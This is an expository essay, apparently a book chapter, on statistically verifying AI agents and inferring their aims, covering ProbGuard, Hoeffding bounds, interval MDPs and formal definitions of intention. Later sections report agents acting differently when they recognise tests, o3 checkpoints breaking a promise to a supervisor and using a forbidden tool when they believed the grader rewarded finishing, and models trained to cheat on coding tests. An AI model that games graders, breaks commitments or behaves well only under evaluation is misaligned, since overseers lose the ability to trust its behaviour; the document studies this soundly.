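Gross notes that language models on a cloud service may give varying answers even when they are set to choose the most likely word each time. Gross and Spieker's scores seem to include an example. Qwen3.5 named a best action on Frozen Lake in 55% of the hard cases and 73% of the randomly selected ones. The lake has only 11 squares where the agent has to choose, fewer than the 20 questions allowed, so both tests probably covered the same squares, with 6 right answers in the first test and 8 in the second. Having the language model write out the weights of a network avoids this problem, because the network doesn't change once the model has finished.

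Most of the computing time is spent generating the language model's answers. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, took more than four hours for the 17 states of the lake. At one second per answer, a chain with a million decisions would take more than 11 days.

The construction saves more when the policy visits a smaller share of the states. The platelet policy reaches 5,209 of about 1.7 million states. In the 2022 study, Gross and colleagues also tested an agent that dodges two moving obstacles on a 10 by 10 grid. Its chain still had 1 million of the 1.08 million states, but only a quarter of the transitions, because it kept one action per state. That reduction let Storm check the chain on a laptop that had run out of memory on the full MDP. On a 12 by 12 grid, the chain was also too large to check.

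All these checks also require someone to write down the MDP first, which is easy for a frozen lake and much harder for an agent that sends emails or edits files. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers specify and verify the behaviour of such agents, found no study in its collection that applied this kind of PCTL checking to the agents' plans.

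## A tool-using agent known only from its records

For an agent that does household chores or handles files, usually nobody knows the probabilities of each action's results, so nobody can write down its MDP. The operator may only have logs of earlier runs. An analyst can count how many of those runs met the requirement, or use the logs to estimate a Markov chain and check whether the chain meets the requirement.

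Researchers rarely use probabilistic models to check such agents. Of the 38 studies that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* classifies by formal basis, 13 use temporal logic and only one, ProbGuard, uses a probabilistic model. A repeat of the survey's search in September 2026 found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed, one of which also uses a probabilistic model.

### From logs to a Markov chain

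*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; earlier called Pro2Guard) learns a Markov chain from logs and uses it to predict whether a run will become unsafe. In its main example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert picks a few yes/no questions, here whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. The program treats all situations with the same answers as one abstract state. To estimate the probability of moving from one state to another, it counts how often the second follows the first and divides by the number of visits to the first. In the paper's illustration, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turns it on in the next step with probability 31/184, or about 17%.

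Suppose we have 100 logs of runs that start in the kitchen with the stove on, with these counts:

| From | To | Count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen | Stove off, run ends | 75 | 0.6 |
| In the kitchen | Out of the kitchen | 50 | 0.4 |
| Out of the kitchen | Back in the kitchen | 25 | 0.5 |
| Out of the kitchen | Away too long, run ends | 25 | 0.5 |

Let x be the probability of a violation when starting in the kitchen, and y the probability when starting outside it. Then x = 0.4y and y = 0.5 + 0.5x, which gives x = 0.25 and y = 0.625. ProbGuard uses PRISM for this calculation.

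We could have found the 0.25 by counting, since 25 of the 100 runs ended in a violation. Counting and the chain always give the same answer for the start of a run if every run ends with the outcome decided and the estimates are plain frequencies. The chain is more useful for finding probabilities partway through a run, such as the 0.625 for an agent that has just left the kitchen.

Plain frequencies give a probability of 0 to any transition that doesn't occur in the logs, even if it is possible. Wang and colleagues therefore add 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible:

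estimate = (count + 1) / (visits + number of possible next states)

This is called Laplace smoothing. It makes little difference to the kitchen example, but it can matter a lot in a state that the system rarely leaves. Suppose a car spends 3,000 steps in a state and leaves it three times, always safely. Plain frequencies give a collision probability of 0. Smoothing changes the exit counts to four safe exits and one collision, which gives a probability of 0.2. The data don't really support either number, because they include only three exits.

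### How many runs a verdict needs

Estimating a probability from sampled runs, instead of calculating it from a model, is called statistical model checking. Hoeffding's bound states that in n independent runs, the observed share of successes differs from the true probability by more than ε with probability at most

2 · exp(−2nε²)

We need 1,060 runs to estimate the agent's probability of success to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. If the agent succeeds in 83% of them, the estimated range is 0.78 to 0.88. The verdict on P≥0.8 is then "undecided", because the range includes values on both sides of the threshold. The agent passes if the whole range is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole range is below it.

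A model checker can also leave a verdict undecided when it stops its calculation early, but more computing time usually helps in that case. Here we need more runs, and the number grows quickly as the probability gets closer to the threshold. Confirming P≥0.8 would take 2,944 runs if the observed share stayed at 83%, and 26,492 if it stayed at 81%.

Hoeffding's bound is cautious because it ignores that shares near 0 or 1 vary less than shares near one half. The Clopper–Pearson interval accounts for this. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) uses it to bound the failure rates of an agent's tools. For 880 successes in 1,060 runs, the lower end of the 99% interval is just under 0.8, so the verdict is still "undecided".

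Strict thresholds take many runs to verify, even if no run fails. An agent that succeeds with probability 0.999 completes n runs without a failure with probability 0.999ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 2,995, so we need that many runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the success probability is at least 0.999. If one run fails, we need about 4,740 in total. To show by testing alone, at the same confidence, that failures occur at most once in a billion hours, we would need about three billion hours without a failure.

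These numbers assume that the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. A tester who checks the result after every run and stops as soon as the agent passes will pass too many agents. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, a tool that stops testing when the estimates are precise or stable enough.

### What 30 runs can show

ProbGuard's statistical guarantee has the same form as Hoeffding's bound. With a chosen confidence, the probability calculated from the learned chain is within ε of the true one. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, Wang and colleagues calculated that the household agent, with smoothing, needs between 530 and 100,000 runs, depending on the task. A simulated car, with plain frequencies, needs between 185 and 1,016. Hoeffding's bound also gives 185 for this error and confidence. The guarantee with smoothing requires more runs because it covers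 a whole family of properties, while the one with plain frequencies covers only the property being checked.

So many runs can be needed because small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can add up to a large error in the result. The state in the earlier example loops back to itself with probability 0.999 and goes to the target or to failure with probability 0.0005 each. If we estimate these last two probabilities as 0.0007 and 0.0003, each is off by only 0.0002, but the computed probability of reaching the target changes from 0.5 to 0.7. The car's chain behaves like this, since the car stays in the same abstract state from one step to the next with probability above 0.999. The guarantee would have required an impractical number of runs, so Wang and colleagues dropped smoothing for the car.

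Their experiments used only 30 runs for each scenario or task, for which Hoeffding's bound limits the error to at most 0.25 with 95% confidence. They acknowledge that this is far too few runs for the guarantee and say they wanted to see whether the predictions are useful anyway. We have to judge that by comparing the predictions with what happened.

The car ran on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard raised an alarm when the predicted probability of staying safe fell below a threshold. In all seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, the alarm came beforehand, by 0.01 to 15.84 seconds with a threshold of 0.3 and by 0.77 to 38.66 seconds with a threshold of 0.7.

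But Wang and colleagues also tested the alarm on safe drives. The false-alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. At 0.7, the alarm went off whether or not the drive was safe, so the 38-second warning carried no information. The 0% rate at 0.3 is encouraging, but the safe drives came from only six scenarios. If we count each scenario as one independent trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is 39%.

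The household agent used the language model GPT-4o-mini. Without ProbGuard, 40.63% of its runs became unsafe and 59.38% completed the task, so practically every run did one or the other. In one experiment, the run ended at the first alarm. If we assume that these runs would otherwise have gone as they did without ProbGuard, we can work out how many of the alarms were justified:

| Alarm when predicted safety is below | Runs with an alarm | Share of these that would have become unsafe |
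|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 74% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 44% |

Random alarms would have been justified in 41% of cases, so ProbGuard's alarms were only slightly better than chance. At a threshold of 0.3, the predicted risk is above 70% when an alarm goes off, but only about half of the runs with an alarm would have become unsafe. Wang and colleagues call the probabilities "well-calibrated", meaning they match how often violations occur, but they don't report a comparison of predicted and observed rates.

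### Intervals instead of single numbers

When the estimates are uncertain, we can give each transition a lower and an upper probability. The resulting model is an interval MDP, or an interval Markov chain if the agent's policy is fixed. Suppose an agent has to file a report using an online tool. The logs give these ranges:

| From | Filed | Error message | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
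| Error message | 0.50 to 0.70 | – | 0.30 to 0.50 |

The guaranteed lower bound L(s) on the probability of filing the report is 1 once the agent has filed it and 0 once the report is lost. Everywhere else,

L(s) = min over p of Σ p(t) · L(t)

where the sum runs over the possible next states t, and p can be any choice of probabilities that stays within the ranges and adds up to 1. To find the worst p, we start with the lower end of every range and assign the remaining probability to the worst next states first.

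After an error message, L is 0.50. At the start, the lower ends add up to 0.87, which leaves 0.13 to assign. "Lost" can take 0.08 before it reaches its limit of 0.10, and the other 0.05 goes to "error message", which rises to 0.20. Hence

L(start) = 0.70 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.80

For the upper bound, we assign the remaining probability to the best next states first. This gives 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.70 = 0.926. The verdict depends on the threshold:

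| Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| P≥0.75[F filed] | pass |
| P≥0.85[F filed] | undecided |
| P≥0.95[F filed] | fail |

A "pass" or "fail" verdict is correct if every true probability lies within its range. The confidence in the verdict is therefore the confidence that all the ranges are right at once, so each range must be wider than it would need to be by itself.

In an interval MDP, the agent also chooses among actions. The recursion takes the maximum of this worst-case sum over actions to find the probability that the best policy can guarantee, and the minimum to find a lower bound for every policy.

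The logs contain no data on actions the agent never took, so without other knowledge the probability ranges for those actions go from 0 to 1. This makes it hard to tell whether a threshold is informative. If a hospital robot went "long" in every logged run, we can estimate its success rate accurately, but we don't know whether going "short" would have failed. ProbGuard's chain doesn't separate the agent's choices from chance, so we can't calculate Pmin and Pmax from it. AgentGuard, the other probabilistic system that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* mentions, learns an MDP while the agent is running, but it too needs data on the actions the agent avoids, or a model of what they do.

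*Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) builds interval MDPs for systems whose state consists of continuous quantities, such as positions or temperatures. It divides the range of each quantity into cells and estimates the transitions between cells from data. The error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)), where n is the amount of data and d is the number of quantities. Halving the error therefore takes 32 times as much data for two quantities and 512 times as much for six. Halving the error in a single probability estimated by counting takes four times as much.

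### Memory that the states leave out

A Markov chain uses the same transition probabilities every time it visits a state. If the agent's behaviour depends on something the abstract state leaves out, the chain can be wrong no matter how many runs we log. Wang and colleagues name this as a main threat to their results, and their guarantee doesn't cover it.

The exact counts in the kitchen example's table could come from an agent that never leaves the kitchen in 75 of its 100 runs. In the other 25, it goes out, comes back in time, goes out again and stays away too long. Once this agent has come back to the kitchen, a violation is certain, but the chain still gives a probability of 0.25. The estimate at the start is correct because it is the share of runs that ended in a violation.

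We can fix this by adding another question, "Has the agent been out before?", just as an extra bit could record whether the drone had visited the checkpoint. But each added question can double the number of states, which leaves less data for each state. We also have to suspect that a question matters before we can add it.

ProbGuard's kitchen model has a similar gap. Its state records whether the agent has been away longer than the limit, but not how long it has been away. An agent that left a minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are therefore in the same state and get the same prediction, although Wang and colleagues point out that the risk grows with time. They do add a countdown to the state for traffic rules with a deadline.

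### Errors that occur together

Hoeffding's bound also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose 1,060 runs consist of 53 tasks, each repeated 20 times, and the agent always handles the same task in the same way. Then we effectively have only 53 runs, and the error at 99% confidence is 0.22 instead of 0.05. This concern applies to agents like the household agent in the ProbGuard study, which ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a language model's answers vary as little as possible.

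The same problem arises within a run when an agent relies on several tools that can fail. If two filters each miss 1% of confidential documents and their errors are independent, both will miss about one confidential document in 10,000. If they tend to miss the same documents, both could miss as many as one in 100. Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that methods that assume independence can severely underestimate the risk when an agent uses a chain of tools.

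They therefore calculate an upper bound that holds however the errors are related. In one example, an agent is about to send text based on two messages to an outside service. A classifier gives one message a 0.45 probability of being confidential and the other 0.25. If we judge each message separately with a threshold of 0.5, both count as harmless. But the probability that at least one is confidential is 0.59 if the two are independent, and anywhere between 0.45 and 0.70 if we don't know how they are related. In that case we can't tell whether the risk meets a requirement of at most 0.5, and a cautious monitor acts on the upper bound of 0.70.

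Calculating the exact bound takes too long for real-time use, because the problem grows exponentially with the number of uncertain facts. The paper uses a faster approximation based only on how pairs of facts are related. It may overestimate the risk but never underestimates it, provided the bounds for the individual tools are correct. The paper also assumes that an attacker can't influence when the tools fail. An attacker who knows which documents a filter tends to miss could make the filter's measured failure rate meaningless.

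### Behaviour in tests and in use

A statistical bound applies only to the conditions in which the agent ran. If the logs come from tests and the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, more logs just give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

Suppose an agent acts safely with probability 0.99 when it thinks it is in a test, and with probability 0.80 otherwise. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of ordinary tasks for tests, it is safe in 97% of tests but only 82% of ordinary tasks. Enough test runs would confirm P≥0.95 with high confidence, but the agent would still fail the requirement in ordinary use. This is another case of missing memory, because the agent's policy depends on a belief that the abstract state doesn't include.

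AISI calls this kind of recognition an important limitation of its own sabotage tests. It is also hard to prevent. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (closed-off test environments) had identified the institute by name despite the initial countermeasures.

Models are also harder to compare when they can recognise tests. Suppose a newer model breaks a requirement less often than an older one in the same test, but more often mentions suspecting that it is being tested. We can't tell from the number of violations alone whether the newer model is safer, better at recognising tests, or both.

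An analyst could record in the abstract state whether the agent has mentioned a test, and estimate the probabilities separately for each case. This works only if the agent writes down its suspicions. Logs from ordinary use avoid the problem to the extent that the agent doesn't mistake ordinary tasks for tests. However, they contain few examples of rare situations, and the operator learns about failures only after they have done harm.

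## Same probability, different aims

Even if we know an agent's policy exactly, we may not know what it is trying to achieve. Suppose two robots stand at a junction in the same building, each with three options:

| Option | Enters room R | Reaches room B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through R | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Long way | 0 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The door to R jams with probability 0.1, and a jam ends the run. A robot that enters R always goes on to B, because there is no other way out. One robot, the R-seeker, gets a reward of 10 for entering R, and the other, the B-seeker, gets 10 for reaching B.

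Going through R gives either robot an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. The long way gives the B-seeker 4 and the R-seeker −5, and staying gives either robot 0. Both robots therefore choose the route through R and enter R with probability 0.9.

Since Pmin is 0 and Pmax is 0.9, every threshold above 0 and up to 0.9 is informative, and both robots pass all of them. Both have an intention quotient of 1 for R, and their rewards give them the same strategic obligation to enter R. Their policies produce the same Markov chain, so no other PCTL formula distinguishes them.

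Now the owner of the building adds a side door. It leads to B with the same probability and at the same cost as the way through R, but avoids R. The owner also raises the cost of going through R from 2 to 2.1. The average earnings are then:

| Option | R-seeker | B-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Through R | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Side door | −2 | 7 |
| Long way | −5 | 4 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

The B-seeker switches to the side door, so its probability of entering R falls to 0, while the R-seeker's stays at 0.9. Without the extra penalty of 0.1, the B-seeker would have no reason to prefer either door and could enter R with any probability from 0 to 0.9.

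A pass is evidence about an agent's choice only if some other policy would have failed. Similarly, a high probability of reaching R is evidence that an agent aims at R only if an agent with a different aim would probably have reached it less often. Before the change, the B-seeker would have entered R just as often. After the change, a robot that still enters R is probably not a B-seeker, but it might be aiming for something else in the room, such as a charging point. The side door doesn't rule that out.

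### Aim, means and side effect

Suppose a light comes on whenever a robot enters R, and the light wakes a patient. For the B-seeker, reaching B is the aim, entering R is a means to it, and waking the patient is a side effect. For the R-seeker, entering R is the aim, and both waking the patient and reaching B are side effects. Each of these events has probability 0.9 for both robots.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Bratman for the view that a rational agent with limited resources has to plan to achieve a goal. On Bratman's account, an agent that intends something looks for ways to bring it about, rules out options that conflict with it, and adjusts its behaviour if it runs into trouble. If somebody locked the door to R, the B-seeker would look for another way to B, and the R-seeker for another way into R. If the light failed, neither robot would try to wake the patient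 by other means.

The distinction between means and side effects also matters in ethics. According to the doctrine of double effect, an action with a bad effect is permissible only if the good effects outweigh the bad one and the agent intends the good effects but doesn't intend the bad one, either as an end or as a means. If delivering medicine to B outweighs waking a patient, the doctrine permits the B-seeker to go through R. If R is a sterile room and entering it is the harm, the doctrine forbids that route, because the B-seeker uses the harm as a means.

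The doctrine therefore treats aims and means alike and separates both from side effects, while the side door separates aims from means. An investigator assigning blame may need the first distinction, while a designer predicting what the robot will do in a new building needs the second.

### Two formal definitions of intention

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention in terms of an agent's beliefs and utilities. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had the outcome been settled regardless of what it did.

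To apply the definition to an action a, we first choose a reference set of alternative actions. We then take a set O of outcome variables and fix them at the values they would have under a. The agent intends to affect the variables in O if

EU(a) ≤ max over a′ in the reference set of EU(a′, with O fixed as under a)

and no smaller part of O meets this condition. EU is expected utility by the agent's own beliefs. To intend a particular value of a variable, such as "the robot enters R", the agent must also consider that value possible and like it at least as much as the other possible ones.

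Take the building without the side door, with "stay" as the only alternative. If the robot's entry into R is settled as it would be by going through R, staying earns the R-seeker 9, which is better than 7. It earns the B-seeker 9 as well, since a robot in R goes on to B. If arrival at B is settled instead, staying earns the B-seeker 9 but the R-seeker nothing. If only the waking of the patient is settled, staying earns neither robot anything. Hence:

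| Outcome | R-seeker | B-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Entering R | intended | intended |
| Reaching B | not intended | intended |
| Waking the patient | not intended | not intended |

Both robots intend to enter R, because the definition counts a means as intended. Their intentions differ only with regard to B.

The result changes if the alternative is the long way. Even with entry into R settled, the long way earns the B-seeker at most 10 − 5 = 5, so the B-seeker doesn't intend to enter R. If instead the cost is settled at 2, the long way earns 7, as much as going through R. Compared with the long way, then, the B-seeker intends only to save the extra cost. For the R-seeker, the long way is as good only if both entry into R and the low cost are settled, so it intends both. An alternative that reaches B without entering R therefore distinguishes the two agents' aims, as the side door does.

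Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job that pays the same. They suggest comparing his choice with a default action, or with what society regards as the moral choice, but concede that people may disagree about the right model. As with the intention quotient, we can tell what an agent intends only after specifying the alternatives.

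What an agent intends also depends on the model's variables. In one version of the trolley problem, pulling a lever sends a runaway trolley onto a loop, where hitting one person stops it before it kills five. If "the trolley hits the person" and "the person dies" are separate variables, whoever pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, they intend the death too. Similarly, if the model didn't separate entering R from waking the patient, the B-seeker would intend to wake the patient. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a single variable appropriate if the agent can't imagine one event without the other.

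*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition. In its simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. He would still burn it down if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

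Their full definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π′ and requires

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with the outcomes Y fixed as under π in the settings W)

where a setting is one way in which all the chance events can turn out. Neither Y nor W may contain more than is needed. The hospital building has two settings, one where the door to R works and one where it jams. Compared with staying, both robots intend to enter R when the door works, and neither intends to get stuck when it jams. Only the B-seeker intends to reach B. For these two robots, the definition therefore agrees with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

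The settings matter when chance can bring about the outcome without the agent. Suppose a video app earns reward for watch time, and its user sometimes falls asleep with a video running. This is the best result for the app, but the app can't cause it. Ward and colleagues show that under the older definition, the app intends watch time only when the user falls asleep, whereas under theirs, it intends watch time only when its choice of videos makes the user watch. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. The hospital robot in the side corridor has no choice, so it can't intentionally cause the outcome.

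They also prove that an outcome can be intended only if it lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. For the B-seeker, the path runs from the choice of door through R to B and then to the reward. The R-seeker's path ends with the reward for R, so B isn't on it. Waking the patient isn't on either path. If we know where the reward comes from, we can use this to quickly rule out side effects as intended outcomes.

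### Many rewards, one policy

Usually we don't know the reward and have to infer it from behaviour, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in a 2000 paper that many rewards can make the same policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every policy is then equally good.

In the original building, let r be the reward for entering R and b the reward for reaching B. Going through R is optimal if it is at least as good as staying and as taking the long way:

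0.9(r + b) − 2 ≥ 0

0.9(r + b) − 2 ≥ 0.9b − 5

This means that r + b must be at least 2.22 and r must be at least −3.33. The R-seeker (r = 10, b = 0) and the B-seeker (r = 0, b = 10) both qualify. A robot with r = −3 and b = 10 also qualifies. It loses 3 points every time it enters R, but it still enters R with probability 0.9 because the long way is even worse.

With the side door, a robot that still goes through R must have an r of at least 0.11. This excludes the B-seeker and the robot that dislikes R. It doesn't exclude a robot with r = 0.2 and b = 10, which mainly seeks B and gets a small bonus for passing through R.

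We can distinguish the robot with the small bonus from the R-seeker by raising the cost of going through R. The robot with the small bonus switches to the side door when the extra cost exceeds 0.18. The R-seeker keeps going through R until the extra cost exceeds 7, and then stays at the junction. A series of such tests measures how much a robot values R relative to the costs, provided we know how heavily it weighs those costs. The tests can't determine the absolute size of the reward, because doubling all rewards and costs doesn't change the robot's choices.

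### Can enough environments identify an aim?

For practical purposes, we may not need the exact reward. A designer who wants to know how a robot will behave in a new building doesn't care whether its rewards are 10 and 2 or 20 and 4. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. On this view, if two rewards predict the same behaviour in every environment, there is no further question of which one the agent really pursues.

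They measure how well a proposed goal predicts an agent's choices. For a single choice among n options, the goal predicts each option a with probability

π_β(a) = exp(β · EU(a)) / Σ exp(β · EU(a′))

where the sum runs over all options and β describes how competently the agent pursues the goal. The score is the average logarithm of the probabilities that the goal gives to the agent's choices, plus log n, for whichever β gives the highest result. Choosing at random scores 0, and always choosing the only optimal option scores log n. In their example, a mouse that can go left or right and goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.19. A mouse that always does so scores 0.69.

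The two robots get these scores, with natural logarithms and the costs included in the utility:

| Robot and building | Score for aiming at R | Score for aiming at B |
|---|---|---|
| Either robot, original building | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| R-seeker, with side door | 1.39 | 0.62 |
| B-seeker, with side door | 0.12 | 1.39 |

In the original building, both hypotheses get the highest possible score for both robots, but with the side door the scores differ. The R-seeker still scores 0.62 for B because going through R is almost as good a way to B as the side door, and a higher extra cost would lower this score. The B-seeker scores 0.12 for R rather than 0 because the measure also allows negative values of β, which describe an agent that acts against the goal.

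MacDermott and colleagues prove that this confusion is unavoidable when a means is the only route to an end, and they call such means "pseudo-terminal goals". If a set of intermediate variables blocks every causal path from the agent's decisions to a target, the agent scores at least as high for those variables as for the target, provided we consider every possible utility function over each. If R were the only way to B, we could not tell from any amount of data from that building that the B-seeker doesn't want R for its own sake.

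An experiment on a windy grid with a cliff shows the same difficulty. The goal was enlarged from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and the optimal policy was computed each time. As the goal became easier to reach, the score for the true reward fell, because more policies did well and success was weaker evidence that a policy was aiming at the goal. But a search over possible rewards still found a high score. The optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a reward for just those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

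Ward and colleagues extend the argument for using several environments. Under their behavioural definition of intention, we guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy, so we don't need to know its utility. If another robot is certain to make the delivery to B, the B-seeker stays at the junction, while the R-seeker still goes through R. They prove that this test agrees with their original definition if the agent acts optimally after every such intervention and departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility.

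The test has been applied to an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The agent had therefore not been aiming at the coin, although it had collected the coin reliably in training. An agent trained with the coin in varying places did change its route, which is evidence that it was aiming at the coin.

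This supports the practical case, but the test works only if the intervention changes only the outcome. Ward and colleagues report a case where it failed with GPT-4. The model translated a text containing instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the researchers added that the user already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the added sentence either alerted the model to what the text was about or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm.

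Limited ability can also hide an aim. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(agent's return − random return) / (best return with the agent's abilities − random return)

This method resembles the intention quotient, but the top of its scale is the best the agent itself could do, not the best any policy could do. That maximum is estimated by testing each skill separately. Most of the language models tested in early 2025 could estimate the height of a block quite well from noisy measurements, but did much worse when this was only a step towards building a tower. An agent that builds a poor tower because it can't measure well may still be fully goal-directed. The method assumes a goal and measures how fully the agent uses its abilities to pursue it, so it can't identify which goal the agent has.

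*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines changing an agent's environment with probing the model's activations for information about the goal. The agent behaved consistently when the researchers transformed the environment without making the task harder, but it was less robust to irrelevant cues that looked like goals. Two tests of the same aim can therefore disagree if only one includes such a cue.

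Whether the tests are enough depends on which rival aims they separate. Testing in a thousand buildings without a side door is no better than testing in one for telling the R-seeker from the B-seeker. The problem is harder if the rival aim is to do well in the tests, because that aim leads to good behaviour in every environment where the tester rewards good behaviour.

### Separating aims by changing beliefs

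Reinforcement learning gives language models a strong incentive to aim for high scores from the grader, usually an automated program, that evaluates their outputs during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model with this aim behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two aims in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing what models believed the grader rewards.

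The researchers trained the model further on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe a fictional world where the grader has a certain preference. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve it or suspect a test. The documents describe what the grader rewards but don't show a model acting on it, so the model can't just copy the behaviour.

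Teaching the model about the grader alone would leave the result ambiguous. If it learns that the grader prefers a certain style of code, it may infer that users prefer it too, and adopt the style for their sake. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. In one copy, the grader prefers style f and another party prefers the alternative. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

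gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the other party prefers f

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the other party. The other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law. The styles were harmless Python coding choices, such as single or double quotation marks.

To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the measure identified the right party for all three on short Python tasks. But on the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers think they trained this model less successfully, and point out that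 the original model already favoured the grader. This is plausible, but it makes the size or direction of a single gap weaker evidence than a change in the gap between two versions of a model.

They then examined four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew over the run. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to documents about preferences in general.

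In a further experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it couldn't finish its coding task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates, in about 300 runs each:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
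|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The copy of the late checkpoint that believed the grader rewards honesty kept its promise in 91% of runs, which is enough to confirm P≥0.8[promise kept] with 99% confidence by Hoeffding's bound. But the copy with the opposite belief kept its promise in only 13% of runs. A tester who saw only the first copy might conclude that it aims at honesty, even though much of its honesty depends on what it expects the grader to reward.

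The 87% was close to the checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so most of the gap comes from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often after reading the documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because the documents made honesty more prominent, whichever party preferred it. Comparing the two copies accounts for this, but comparing either one with the original model would not. In a second task, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one.

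As another check, they measured models that Redwood Research had independently trained to cheat on coding tests. For one style of code, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more thoroughly.

The results for o3 come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The researchers also didn't broadly check whether the extra training had changed the models in other ways. Still, the reversal of preferences is much better evidence about aims than a high success rate, because it includes the case where the rival aims lead to different actions.

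It doesn't show whether the grader's approval is an aim or a means. A model may want approval for itself, or it may want to avoid modification so that it can pursue something else later. In the second case, approval is like room R for the B-seeker. To tell these cases apart, we would need a counterpart of the side door, such as a situation in which the grader can no longer affect anything else the model cares about. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motivations close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks.

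### Aiming at a state and missing it

The two robots at the junction know their building. Suppose a third robot also earns 10 for entering R, but has a wrong map. It loses 2 if it takes a lift, which it believes would reach R with probability 0.95, when the true probability is 0.05. The robot expects to earn 7.5 by taking the lift and 7 by using the door, so it takes the lift and enters R in 5% of runs.

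Since Pmax is 0.9, the robot's intention quotient for R is about 0.06. Under the car study's thresholds, this would be evidence that it doesn't intend to enter R. Both formal definitions, applied to the robot's own beliefs, imply that it does. If its entry into R were settled as it expects, staying would earn it 9.5 instead of 7.5, so entering R is its reason for taking the lift.

An agent with a wrong belief can also cause an outcome it wants in a way it doesn't intend. Both papers discuss a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

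Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow us to assess blame using the beliefs the agent should have had instead of its actual ones. A doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug without reading the warnings may believe it is safe. The doctor doesn't intend the harm, but we can still judge the decision by the probabilities in the warnings.

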